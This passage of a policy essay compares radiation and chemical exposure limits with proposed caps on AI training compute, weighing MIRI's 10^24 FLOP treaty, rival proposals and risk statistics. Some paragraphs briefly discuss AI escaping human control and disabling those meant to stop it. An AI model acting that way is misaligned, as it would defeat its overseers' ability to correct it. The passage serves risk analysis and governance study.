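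| 0–100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| 0–50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| 0–20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

The slope gets steeper as the dose range narrows, which is some evidence that small doses do more harm per gray than the straight line implies. But the intervals also get wider. The last row covers doses up to 20 milligray, which a member of the public would accumulate in twenty years at the legal limit. In that range, the data are compatible both with radiation preventing cancer and with a slope nearly eight times the overall estimate.

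A bigger study would help, but the number of people needed rises steeply as the dose falls. The number of extra cancers shrinks in proportion to the dose, while random variation in the cancer rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of people studied. If the dose is a tenth as large, epidemiologists therefore need about a hundred times as many people to detect its effect equally well. To study an average dose of 2 mGy as precisely as INWORKS studied one of about 20 mGy, they would need some 31 million workers.

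LNT fills this gap by assuming that the line from higher doses, where researchers can count extra cancers, continues down to zero dose. *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* (Wojcik and Zölzer, 2024) defends the practice and describes critics on both sides. Some researchers think damaged cells send harmful signals to their neighbours, which would make small doses worse than LNT predicts. Others think small doses stimulate repair, and so do no harm or even some good. According to the review *Risk and Safety in Radiographic Utilization*, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine sees no reliable evidence of extra cancer below 100 mSv a year, and worries that patients will refuse useful scans out of fear.

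The case for extending the line has grown stronger, though. Wojcik and Zölzer point to a study of almost a million children who had CT scans, which found significantly more blood cancers at doses of only 10 to 15 mGy. They also cite a 2021 review by the UN's scientific committee on radiation, which concluded that what biologists know about DNA damage implies no threshold down to at least 10 mGy. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the NRC still uses LNT because it sees no alternative ready to replace it.

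Even so, the dispute covers a narrow range of risks. Under LNT, the risk at 1 mSv is about 1 in 18,000. If there is a threshold above that dose, the risk is zero. If the slope is eight times as steep as ICRP assumes, the risk is about 1 in 2,300. Nobody in the debate thinks 1 mSv might kill a tenth of the people who receive it, because evidence at higher doses rules that out.

### What AI researchers measure instead

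AI researchers have plenty of curves too, but none with training compute on one axis and an observed probability of catastrophe on the other.

The scaling laws that relate compute to loss are the closest in form to a dose-response curve for AI. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) gives the best-known early version, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The relation holds over many orders of magnitude, and as a curve fit it compares well with anything in radiation epidemiology. But it predicts loss rather than harm, like a radiation curve that precisely relates dose to broken DNA in a dish of cells but gives no information about tumours.

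Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why they could not simply read that ceiling off such a curve. A loss value means nothing until someone ties it to real-world abilities, which is notoriously difficult. Scaling laws also assume fixed training methods and data, both of which are improving rapidly.

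Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, come a step closer to measuring harm. But they show only whether a model has an ability, not how often people would use it to hurt others or how badly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found broad agreement that benchmark scores are insufficient for estimating risk. Models also reach the top of many tests, after which the scores are no longer informative.

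Biology illustrates the gap between a model's test score and its consequences. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result would be alarming if a beginner with o3 could do what a virologist does. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial, as medical researchers do for drugs.

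In one study, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, with no training beyond safety and the use of AI models. They had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of the group with AI and 6.6 percent of the group without it, and chance could easily explain the difference.

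The trial left open the possibility that AI helped. Participants with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55) and generally got further through the procedures before failing. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is the closest thing in the AI literature to a toxicologist's experiment, with a treated group and a control group. But it tested only one "dose", access to the models available one summer, and newer models are considerably more capable. No one knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects, as GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges.

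So far, people have relied on careful guesses to get from laboratory skill to the risk of an actual epidemic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists for the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They then asked how the answer would change if a repeat of the trial found more success. The median estimate was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of novices succeeded at the core tasks, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did.

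Those two points make a sort of dose-response curve, in which ten times as much success gives about four times the risk. But both points are opinions, and the people who gave them did badly on the question that could be checked. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists did worst, with a median of 40 percent. On the outbreak itself, a quarter of respondents initially put the chance at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

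Incident reports at least record things that happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts the incidents that the OECD collects from the media, which rose overall between January 2020 and August 2026. The rise might reflect more dangerous models, more users or more interest from journalists. Estimating risk from these incidents would also require data on how many people used which models and for how long. INWORKS gets its equivalent exposure data from employment records and badges. Jackson and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell how much an AI system contributed to an incident. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities, for example, do not normally record whether an attacker had AI help.

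Expert surveys are the only common source of a probability for catastrophe itself. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 1,321 AI researchers who gave a probability that future AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The median is fairly stable across wordings. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports medians of 5 or 10 percent for all four versions of the question. This shows that researchers answer consistently, but they could all be wrong in the same direction.

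Kauk also asked 241 language models the question, and their answers agreed much more closely, at about 10 percent. Kauk doubts that the models judged independently, since they have probably learned from what people wrote about the same surveys.

The question does not mention compute. A researcher who answers 5 percent has not said whether the figure would fall to 4 percent or to 0.1 percent if governments stopped all training above 10^24 FLOP, so the answer does not show how much a ceiling would help.

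### Calculating the risk from its parts

Some researchers have started to build the missing curve from smaller pieces. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a risk into three quantities and multiply them:

expected harm = how often people try × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

Suppose criminals attempt a type of cyberattack 1,000 times a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If an AI model doubles the success rate, the expected loss doubles. In practice, Murray and colleagues divide an attack into many steps and ask experts how a model with a given benchmark score would change each one. The experts give ranges, and a computer draws thousands of random values from them to find the spread of possible losses.

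*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes this approach furthest. It starts from the hardest benchmark task that an AI can complete and estimates the expected annual loss in dollars. This has the form of a dose-response curve, although much of it comes from expert judgement and its input is a test score instead of FLOP. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent without good reason. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next.

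For loss of control over AI, researchers have much less to multiply. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores 13 leading models on how near they are to conditions in which they might escape human control. This could be useful for ranking models, but the score is not a probability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) does give a probability, using a method from the study of survival times. It adds up a hazard for each month that the world spends at a level of capability and another for each further step in capability. If the total hazard is H, then:

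probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

In its main scenario, the paper assumes a probability of 75 percent and derives the hazard from it, which is ln 4, or about 1.39. It also assumes that three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of AI's development. One parameter, 0.086116 per month, is given to five significant figures but comes from fitting the model to somebody's judgement of the risk. The model is a reasonable way to compare policies for someone who already accepts that judgement, but it gives nobody else evidence of how dangerous AI is. Its horizontal axis is capability, so using it to set a compute ceiling would also require a conversion from compute to capability.

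*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed system for monitoring AI risk, gives each AI system an initial risk estimate based partly on its computing resources, then updates the estimate as evidence comes in. The hardware risk depends on the application, and an amount of computing power appropriate for a hospital may be excessive elsewhere, so a regulator could not derive a single risk per FLOP from *CENTRY*.

Supporters of compute limits generally acknowledge that there is no dose-response curve relating training compute to harm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI, contrasts aviation, where historical data and known types of failure allow risk to be quantified precisely, with advanced AI, where they don't.

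### Extrapolating down and extrapolating up

Regulators who set a dose limit extrapolate downward from observed harm. They know that the extra risk is zero when the extra dose is zero, and roughly what it is at 100 mGy. The disputed part of the curve lies between these two points, so the risk there can't be very large unless it rises as the dose falls.

Setting a compute ceiling, by contrast, requires extrapolating upward from the absence of harm. Developers have trained many models without a catastrophe, which puts the lower end of the curve close to zero, but there are no data for the upper end. The risk might stay negligible at a thousand times today's compute or rise steeply just above the largest model so far, and the existing record is equally compatible with both.

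A ceiling is justified only if training below it is safe enough to permit and training above it is dangerous enough to forbid. Experience so far supports the first condition reasonably well for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, at least with present methods, because developers have already trained models with well over that amount of compute. It does not support the second, because even MIRI does not consider today's leading models dangerous in the relevant sense.

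MIRI appeals to caution. It compares the world to a driver in thick fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is, and who should therefore brake hard. That is good advice for a driver who knows the cliff exists, but the evidence for an AI catastrophe consists of theoretical arguments and the very divided opinions of experts. Even if those arguments are strong, nobody has located the danger threshold from observed catastrophes. The safety margin below that threshold would also need a justification.

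Much of the public dose limit's authority comes from harm observed at higher doses. This weakens a reply that defenders of ceilings can make, that governments limit 1 mSv of radiation even though nobody has observed a death from it. If epidemiologists had only had records of people who received less than 10 mGy, and had seen no extra cancers among them, they could not have calculated the slope of the LNT model. They would have had to argue from biology that larger doses might be deadly, which is roughly where the argument about compute stands now.

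### Three hundred models without a catastrophe

An absence of harm does still carry some information, and statisticians have a simple way to say how much. Suppose that developers have released 300 models and none has caused a catastrophe. This is a realistic number, since the online catalogue from which Kauk chose models had 344 after the removal of duplicates. Let p be the chance that any one of them would cause a catastrophe, and suppose that p is the same for all of them and that they are independent. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in 300 models is then:

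(1 − p)^300

If p were 5 percent, the chance of a clean record would be about 2 in 10 million, so 5 percent is hardly credible. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a 5 percent chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.00994, or about 1 percent. For a reasonably large number of trials n, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

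If developers release 300 models without a catastrophe, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the risk was no more than about 1 percent per model. That is a weak assurance, because if the risk were 1 percent, releasing another 100 models of the same kind would bring a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. To lower the bound to 5.5 in 100,000, the yearly risk at the public radiation limit, developers would need to release about 55,000 models without a catastrophe.

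The bound also applies only to models like those 300. Toxicologists who see no liver damage in 300 rats at 5 milligrams per kilogram can put the same 1 percent bound on the risk at that dose, but they have learned nothing about the risk at 50. Likewise, the clean record does not extend to a model trained with ten times the compute, which is the kind a ceiling is meant to prevent. The bound also assumes that the 300 releases are independent, which is doubtful. Many models are minor variations on others, so the releases may amount to far fewer separate tests.

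Some harm may also come too late to appear in the record. INWORKS excluded the last ten years of exposure because cancers take time to appear. A model may also do its worst damage long after its release, perhaps when somebody steals it or connects it to new tools, and many of the 300 would have been in use for only a year or two. The record would also show no extinctions whatever the risk, because nobody would survive one to record it.

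### Learning from smaller harms

AI causes harm short of catastrophe, so defenders of ceilings might hope that these cases will eventually supply part of the curve. Cybercrime is the best candidate because attacks are common, victims lose measurable amounts of money, and records exist from before criminals had AI. If losses grow as AI improves, researchers can compare the growth with their predictions and correct their risk models. Murray and colleagues stress this advantage of using numbers, since a prediction of ten times the damage is easy to check against actual losses. They name biological weapons as an exception to the general shortage of evidence, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on how often they occur.

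Nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of accidents they had never seen. Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor disaster down into smaller events, such as a failed component or an operator's mistake, assigned each a probability, and combined these to get the probability of the disaster. Aviation regulators also go far beyond what they could learn by counting crashes. Murray and colleagues cite an American rule that failures bad enough to prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure.

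This is probably the most promising route to a real AI risk curve, and it shows that regulators do not have to wait for a catastrophe. It works for reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do the same for general-purpose AI, which people use for almost anything and which can fail in ways that look like success. The records are also getting worse in one respect, because as AI becomes a normal part of criminals' work, researchers will find it harder to know what an attack would have achieved without it.

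A curve from cybercrime would still help in judging the risk of larger cyberattacks, which use similar methods. Extending it to a loss of control over AI would be much more speculative, because people using a model to steal and a model escaping its developers are different processes. The history of radiation is a reason for some caution. Wojcik and Zölzer recount that for much of the first half of the twentieth century, specialists commonly assumed radiation did no harm below a threshold. This was true of the injuries they knew best, such as skin burns. They abandoned the assumption for cancer only after learning more about how radiation causes it.

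## Setting a safety margin without a known harmful level

Toxicologists can set an exposure limit by dividing a NOAEL by an uncertainty factor, which takes much less information than a full dose-response curve. If this method worked for compute too, regulators could take an amount of training compute that has proved tolerable and set the ceiling a generous margin below it.

### The factor of 100

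Suppose toxicologists feed a food additive to several groups of rats. The group on 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day develops kidney damage and the group on 10 does not, so the NOAEL is 10. The toxicologists divide it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

10 mg/kg ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg/kg

A person who weighs 70 kilograms could then eat 7 milligrams a day for life.

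Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the safety factor of 100 in 1954. The choice was arbitrary, according to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*. In 1957 an expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies accepted the factor as an adequate margin "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee meant it to cover differences between species, illness in the population, errors in estimating how much people eat, and the chance that several chemicals do more harm together than separately. Toxicologists began to interpret the factor as 10 × 10 only later, as the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) notes in its *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*.

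Toxicologists now have better grounds for the two factors of ten than Lehman and Fitzhugh had, because they know the effects of many substances, especially medicines, on both animals and people. The World Health Organization splits each ten into two smaller factors, one for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and one for how strongly the tissues react to it. For the step from animals to people, these are 4 and 2.5. If toxicologists can compare the amounts that build up in the bodies of rats and people, instead of the amounts eaten, they can drop the 4, and the total factor falls from 100 to 25.

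Gaps in the evidence increase the factor. If even the lowest dose did harm, there is no NOAEL, and according to FEMA, the American emergency-management agency, assessors often divide that lowest dose by a further 3 or 10. They typically do the same when nobody has studied a type of harm they have reason to suspect. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in risk assessment* says that a study too short to represent long exposure can also justify an extra factor. If the rats on 10 milligrams had shown slight damage and no group had received less, another factor of 10 would cut the limit to 0.01 milligrams.

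Factors above 100 are common in practice. *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan* examined 46 Japanese limits. Of the 34 that came from animal studies, 21 used a factor of 1,000 and three used 3,000. The other twelve came from studies of people, and none used a factor above 10. Six of those twelve used a factor of 1, which means no margin. The factor thus depends mostly on how good the evidence is.

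*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* argues that uncertainty factors are not arbitrary, partly by citing an old maxim about accepting as much precision as the subject allows. It also points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses five factors, of which only two reduce the risk. The other three convert a result from one situation to another, such as from rats to people. If people are ten times as sensitive as rats, dividing by 10 gives them only the same protection as the rats had.

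The NOAEL is limited to the doses tested. Even if the rats' kidneys could tolerate 25 milligrams, the study would still give a NOAEL of 10. The National Academies' *Review of EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Process* (2014) notes that assessors therefore prefer a "benchmark dose" where the data allow it. They fit a curve to all the results and read off the dose that would cause a small, chosen amount of harm, such as illness in an extra 10 percent of the animals. This makes better use of the study, but it needs a dose-response curve, which compute does not have.

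### Chemicals that nobody has tested

Food contains traces of many chemicals that nobody has tested in animals. For these, regulators can use the threshold of toxicological concern, an intake low enough that they expect negligible risk even without data on the chemical itself. They first sort the chemical into one of three classes by answering a series of 33 questions about its molecular structure. *Recent Trends and Challenges on the Non-Targeted Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a paper on substances from plastic packaging, gives the thresholds as 30, 9 and 1.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, with the lowest for structures that suggest high toxicity.

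These numbers come from tests on other chemicals. For the most toxic class, toxicologists collected the no-effect levels and found the value that about 95 percent of them exceed, roughly 0.15 milligrams per kilogram a day. Dividing this by the usual 100 gives 1.5 micrograms per kilogram a day. An untested chemical in the class is probably not more toxic than 95 percent of the tested ones, though it could be.

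EFSA used this method in its *Scientific Opinion of Flavouring Group Evaluation 411 (FGE.411)*. The flavouring belonged to the most toxic class, for which the threshold is 90 micrograms a day for a person of 60 kilograms. EFSA estimated that adults might consume 225 micrograms a day, but it moved on to the next step of the evaluation instead of rejecting the flavouring on that basis. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as a tool for screening and setting priorities, which makes it a threshold rather than a ceiling in the terms used for AI. The guidance rules out the method wherever European law requires a company to submit toxicity data.

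The threshold of toxicological concern also does not apply to some substances. *Prioritization of chemicals in food for risk assessment by integrating exposure estimates* excluded metals, chemicals that accumulate in the body, and relatives of aflatoxin, a potent poison made by mould. *Derivation of New Threshold of Toxicological Concern Values for Exposure via Inhalation* explains that some substances are excluded because the underlying data contain nothing similar to them.

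Toxicologists know at what dose many of the chemicals in their database start to do harm, but nobody knows the equivalent for any family of AI models. A regulator who judged an untrained model in the same way, by comparing it with existing models of similar design, would therefore have no known harmful level to work from. A model much larger than any before it would also have no close relatives in the data, so under the toxicologists' rule the regulator would have to exclude it.

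### What could stand in for the NOAEL

The natural starting point is the training compute of the largest model so far that people have judged tolerable. If that is 10^26 FLOP, dividing by a safety factor of 100 gives 10^24, which happens to be the ceiling MIRI's researchers propose. They did not calculate it that way, and a factor of 10 or 1,000 would give a different ceiling from theirs.

In a well-designed animal study, the highest dose does some harm. This confirms that the researchers can detect harm and shows them which organs to watch. No training run has provided the same evidence for catastrophic risk, so when testers find no danger in a model, it could be safe or they could have looked in the wrong places.

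The next difficulty is deciding what the uncertainty factors would represent. Instead of differences between rats and people, one factor might cover improvements made after pretraining, which can be worth a fivefold to twentyfold increase in compute by the estimates that Heim and Koessler accepted. A second might cover better training methods that appear before the rule takes effect. If the first factor is 10 and the second is 9, their product is 90, so a combined factor of about 100 is not absurd.

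However, both of these are conversions, like the step from rats to people. They would keep a future model about as capable as one that people already tolerate, and any safety margin would have to be added separately. Toxicologists can justify a factor for sensitive people by measuring how much people differ. No comparable data exist on how far above today's models the danger begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* asks for "a substantial safety margin" until tests of AI capabilities improve, but does not suggest a size.

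### The reasoning behind 10^24

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the best worked example of how people choose a ceiling in practice, because MIRI has published the reasoning. The treaty would start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, prohibit post-training above 10^23, and set the training ceiling at 10^24.

The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. At full speed, these would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about a week to reach 10^22, so hobbyists are unlikely to reach even the lower figure by accident. The post-training limit is mainly for models that exist before the treaty. Developers have published the parameters of many of these, so governments could not stop people from using them, but could try to stop anyone from improving them much.

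That limit is fairly strict. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and that of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, at about 4 × 10^24. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that the additional training used several times more than 10^23 FLOP.

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. It compares the situation to a driver approaching a cliff in fog. A driver who brakes stops roughly where the car already is, so the comparison supports a ceiling at the size of the largest existing model. MIRI proposes a far lower ceiling, which is more like reversing than braking.

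The leading models may already be close to a harmful level, which is one reason to set the ceiling lower. MIRI points out that AI companies can no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. MIRI also considers it plausible that AI will be able to do advanced AI research by itself within a couple of years.

The other reason is the expected delay before a treaty takes effect. MIRI assumed a delay of one to two years, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on the treaty's first day would then be as capable as one that needed between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI chose the number. MIRI suspects that the true rate is much faster, which would make this allowance too small.

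The delay explains only part of the gap. If the largest tolerated model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a ninefold allowance for the delay would lower the ceiling to about 10^25. The remaining factor of ten reflects a judgement about how near today's models are to danger, and someone who thinks they are further away could reasonably leave it out.

MIRI calls its choice a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the treaty starts. The treaty would ban most research into better methods, and inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors would not monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that illegal research would not make those runs dangerous. Scher and colleagues say negotiators should treat their numbers "only as guesses".

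Scher and colleagues take their precedents from arms control instead of toxicology. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 several powers scrapped warships they already had. Governments can evidently agree on a numerical limit, even one below what they already possess. But as Scher and colleagues say, a precedent shows that countries can carry out a plan, not that the plan will work, so the naval treaty doesn't help in choosing between compute ceilings of 10^24 and 10^25.

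### A thousandfold disagreement

Others who share MIRI's fears have chosen very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international control of AI and found that four strictly limited training compute. Besides MIRI's treaty, these were *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* (a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for 20 years), and an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who sets out his limit in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Miotti had also co-written an earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

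| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Lighter duties begin at |
|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The 10^25 figure is less firm than the others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny", which sounds more like a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit, and their reading carries weight because Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers.

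A thousandfold range would be extraordinary for an exposure limit, but it is a smaller disagreement for a compute ceiling because capability does not rise in proportion to compute. With radiation, one expert would limit the public to 1 mSv a year and another to 1,000 mSv, which by ICRP's coefficient carries a 5.5 percent risk for each year of exposure. Under the early scaling law described above, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers a model's loss by about 29 percent, but nobody knows how much danger that would add.

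Part of the difference comes from the starting point. Aguirre chose 10^27 because no AI system had been trained with that much compute at the time, and would adjust it as researchers learn how capability grows with compute. That ceiling is just above the largest training runs of the time, while MIRI's is some way below them. Aguirre's starting point is acceptable to someone who thinks the leading models are still far from dangerous, but not to someone who thinks the next generation might be able to automate AI research, because the ceiling would permit that generation.

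The ceiling also has a different purpose in each proposal. Aguirre wants it to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and concedes that it probably won't prevent an AGI capable of serious harm unless it is quite low. Aguirre would use strict liability and licensing to deal with such models. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research, because they do not trust regulators to manage what comes after.

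The limits also differ in what they count. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's total includes the compute used to prepare its data and, if the model was distilled, its teacher's compute. A limit of 10^27 FLOP on this total is stricter than the same limit on a single training run, but probably not by enough to close much of a thousandfold gap.

MIRI's treaty would ban research into more efficient training, so its ceiling should last longer and could start higher than Aguirre's. Aguirre's proposal contains no such ban. If training efficiency tripled each year, developers would need only a little over six years to do with 10^24 FLOP what now takes 10^27. Yet MIRI's ceiling is the lower one, so the two proposals seem to reflect different overall judgements about how much danger is near, rather than different values in the same calculation.

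Miotti's earlier proposal put the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, and the later one put it at 10^27. Nobody had discovered in the meantime where harm begins, so the change must reflect a different view of what a ceiling should do or what governments might accept. The thresholds now in law may have no firmer basis. A commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post suggested that political feasibility had determined them more than any safety analysis had, and one of the post's authors agreed.

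### The price of a low ceiling

If the danger begins at some unknown point, a lower ceiling is more likely to be below it. But toxicologists do not always want the largest margin. They can be strict about a food colouring because manufacturers can use another one, whereas doctors accept much narrower margins for a cancer drug. A compute ceiling would forbid models that may have no substitute, and MIRI agrees that one set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table".

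Scher and colleagues try to limit the loss. The treaty would leave existing models in use and let its technical body allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The world would still give up better general-purpose models, perhaps for decades. Whether that is too much depends on the probability of catastrophe, and the loss looks small to anyone who puts that probability near 10 percent.

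Existing models also weaken a low ceiling, because it cannot remove them. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. The longer governments wait, the more models will already exceed the ceiling when it takes effect. If one of these turned out to be dangerous, a limit on new training would come too late. Exposure limits for most chemicals avoid this problem because people can stop taking in more.

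A low ceiling is also much harder to enforce. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. Many organisations could therefore afford to break the rule, and they would be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outsiders could spot a hidden data centre, mainly by its cooling equipment and electricity use. The table below combines their descriptions with the training time each facility would need if every H100 ran at its full rated speed. Real training would take perhaps two or three times as long.

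| Number of H100s | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |

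Exceeding 10^27 FLOP within a year would take tens of thousands of these chips, and satellites can usually find a facility that large unless its owner makes an effort to hide it. The chips needed to exceed 10^24 FLOP in a year would fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one that used more than 10 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 H100s use, and missed all four smaller ones.

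MIRI acknowledges that ease of monitoring is a reason for a higher ceiling, but gives it little weight. Its treaty relies more on tracking chips, which only a few companies can make, than on spotting buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work well for new chips, but they estimate that roughly a million chips already sold have no traceable owner, enough for thousands of hidden containers.

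Another commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day, so no inspectorate could enforce a ceiling that low. Regulators of chemicals face a milder version of this problem, since they can't enforce a limit on pesticide residues below the smallest amount that a laboratory can measure. What inspectors can detect therefore restricts how large the safety margin can be, regardless of where the danger begins.

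## Many small harms and a single catastrophe

If a million people each receive 1 mSv, ICRP's risk coefficient gives an expected total of about 55 cancer cases:

1,000,000 × 0.000055 = 55

ICRP warns against treating such a product as a forecast, but the product does illustrate the kind of harm a dose limit tolerates. Radiation would harm about 55 people in a million, nobody would know which ones, and chance would typically move the total by only about 7 in either direction. If the true risk were three times as high, about 165 people would be harmed. Underestimating the risk by that much would be a serious mistake, but society would survive it and could correct it.

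The correction would have to come from data on people with higher doses, because even 165 extra cases among the million could not be distinguished from the ordinary variation in cancer. ICRP has already corrected an error of this size. In 1977 it assumed a fatal cancer risk of a little over 1 percent per sievert. By 1990, longer follow-up of the Japanese survivors and better estimates of their doses had raised the figure for workers to 4 percent, and ICRP lowered its limit. People who had worked near the old limit had run about three times the risk that ICRP intended. Some of them presumably died as a result, but the lower limit better protected later workers.

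### The same expected number of deaths

Suppose two hazards threaten all 8 billion people on Earth. The first gives each person an independent 5.5 in 100,000 chance of dying. The second has a 5.5 in 100,000 chance of killing everybody at once. The expected number of deaths is 440,000 in both cases, but the first hazard would almost certainly kill within 2,000 of that number, while the second would kill either nobody or all 8 billion.

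Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by counting deaths. If one regulator put the chance at 5.5 in 100,000 and another put it at 5 percent, both would most likely see nothing happen. If the catastrophe did happen, no regulator would be left to revise the estimate. It would also prevent later generations from existing, so anyone who cares about them will consider the risk far worse than the expected number of deaths suggests.

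An error can also destroy the means of correcting it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Six years later, engineers sent it new software to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a fix. A radiation limit that is too high leaves hospitals and cancer registries intact, but an AI that escaped human control might disable the people who were supposed to stop it.

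Dose limits also benefit from there being people outside the exposed group. Epidemiologists can compare heavily exposed workers with lightly exposed ones, and a French worker's limit protects that worker whatever other countries do. By contrast, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) raises the concern that a superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten people everywhere. A country that observed a compute ceiling alone would gain little protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

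Most AI harms are not of this kind. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and biological attacks, though these might be terrible. They mainly use "irreversible" for AI that permanently takes power away from people, and they propose their ceiling chiefly in response to that possibility.

### Counting the runs

If ten times as many people work in nuclear plants, ten times as many may get cancer, but each worker's risk stays the same. If a training run could cause a catastrophe that would kill everyone, each additional run adds to the risk that every person faces. A limit on the size of each run therefore does not limit the total risk.

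If each of n runs has the same independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, then:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^n

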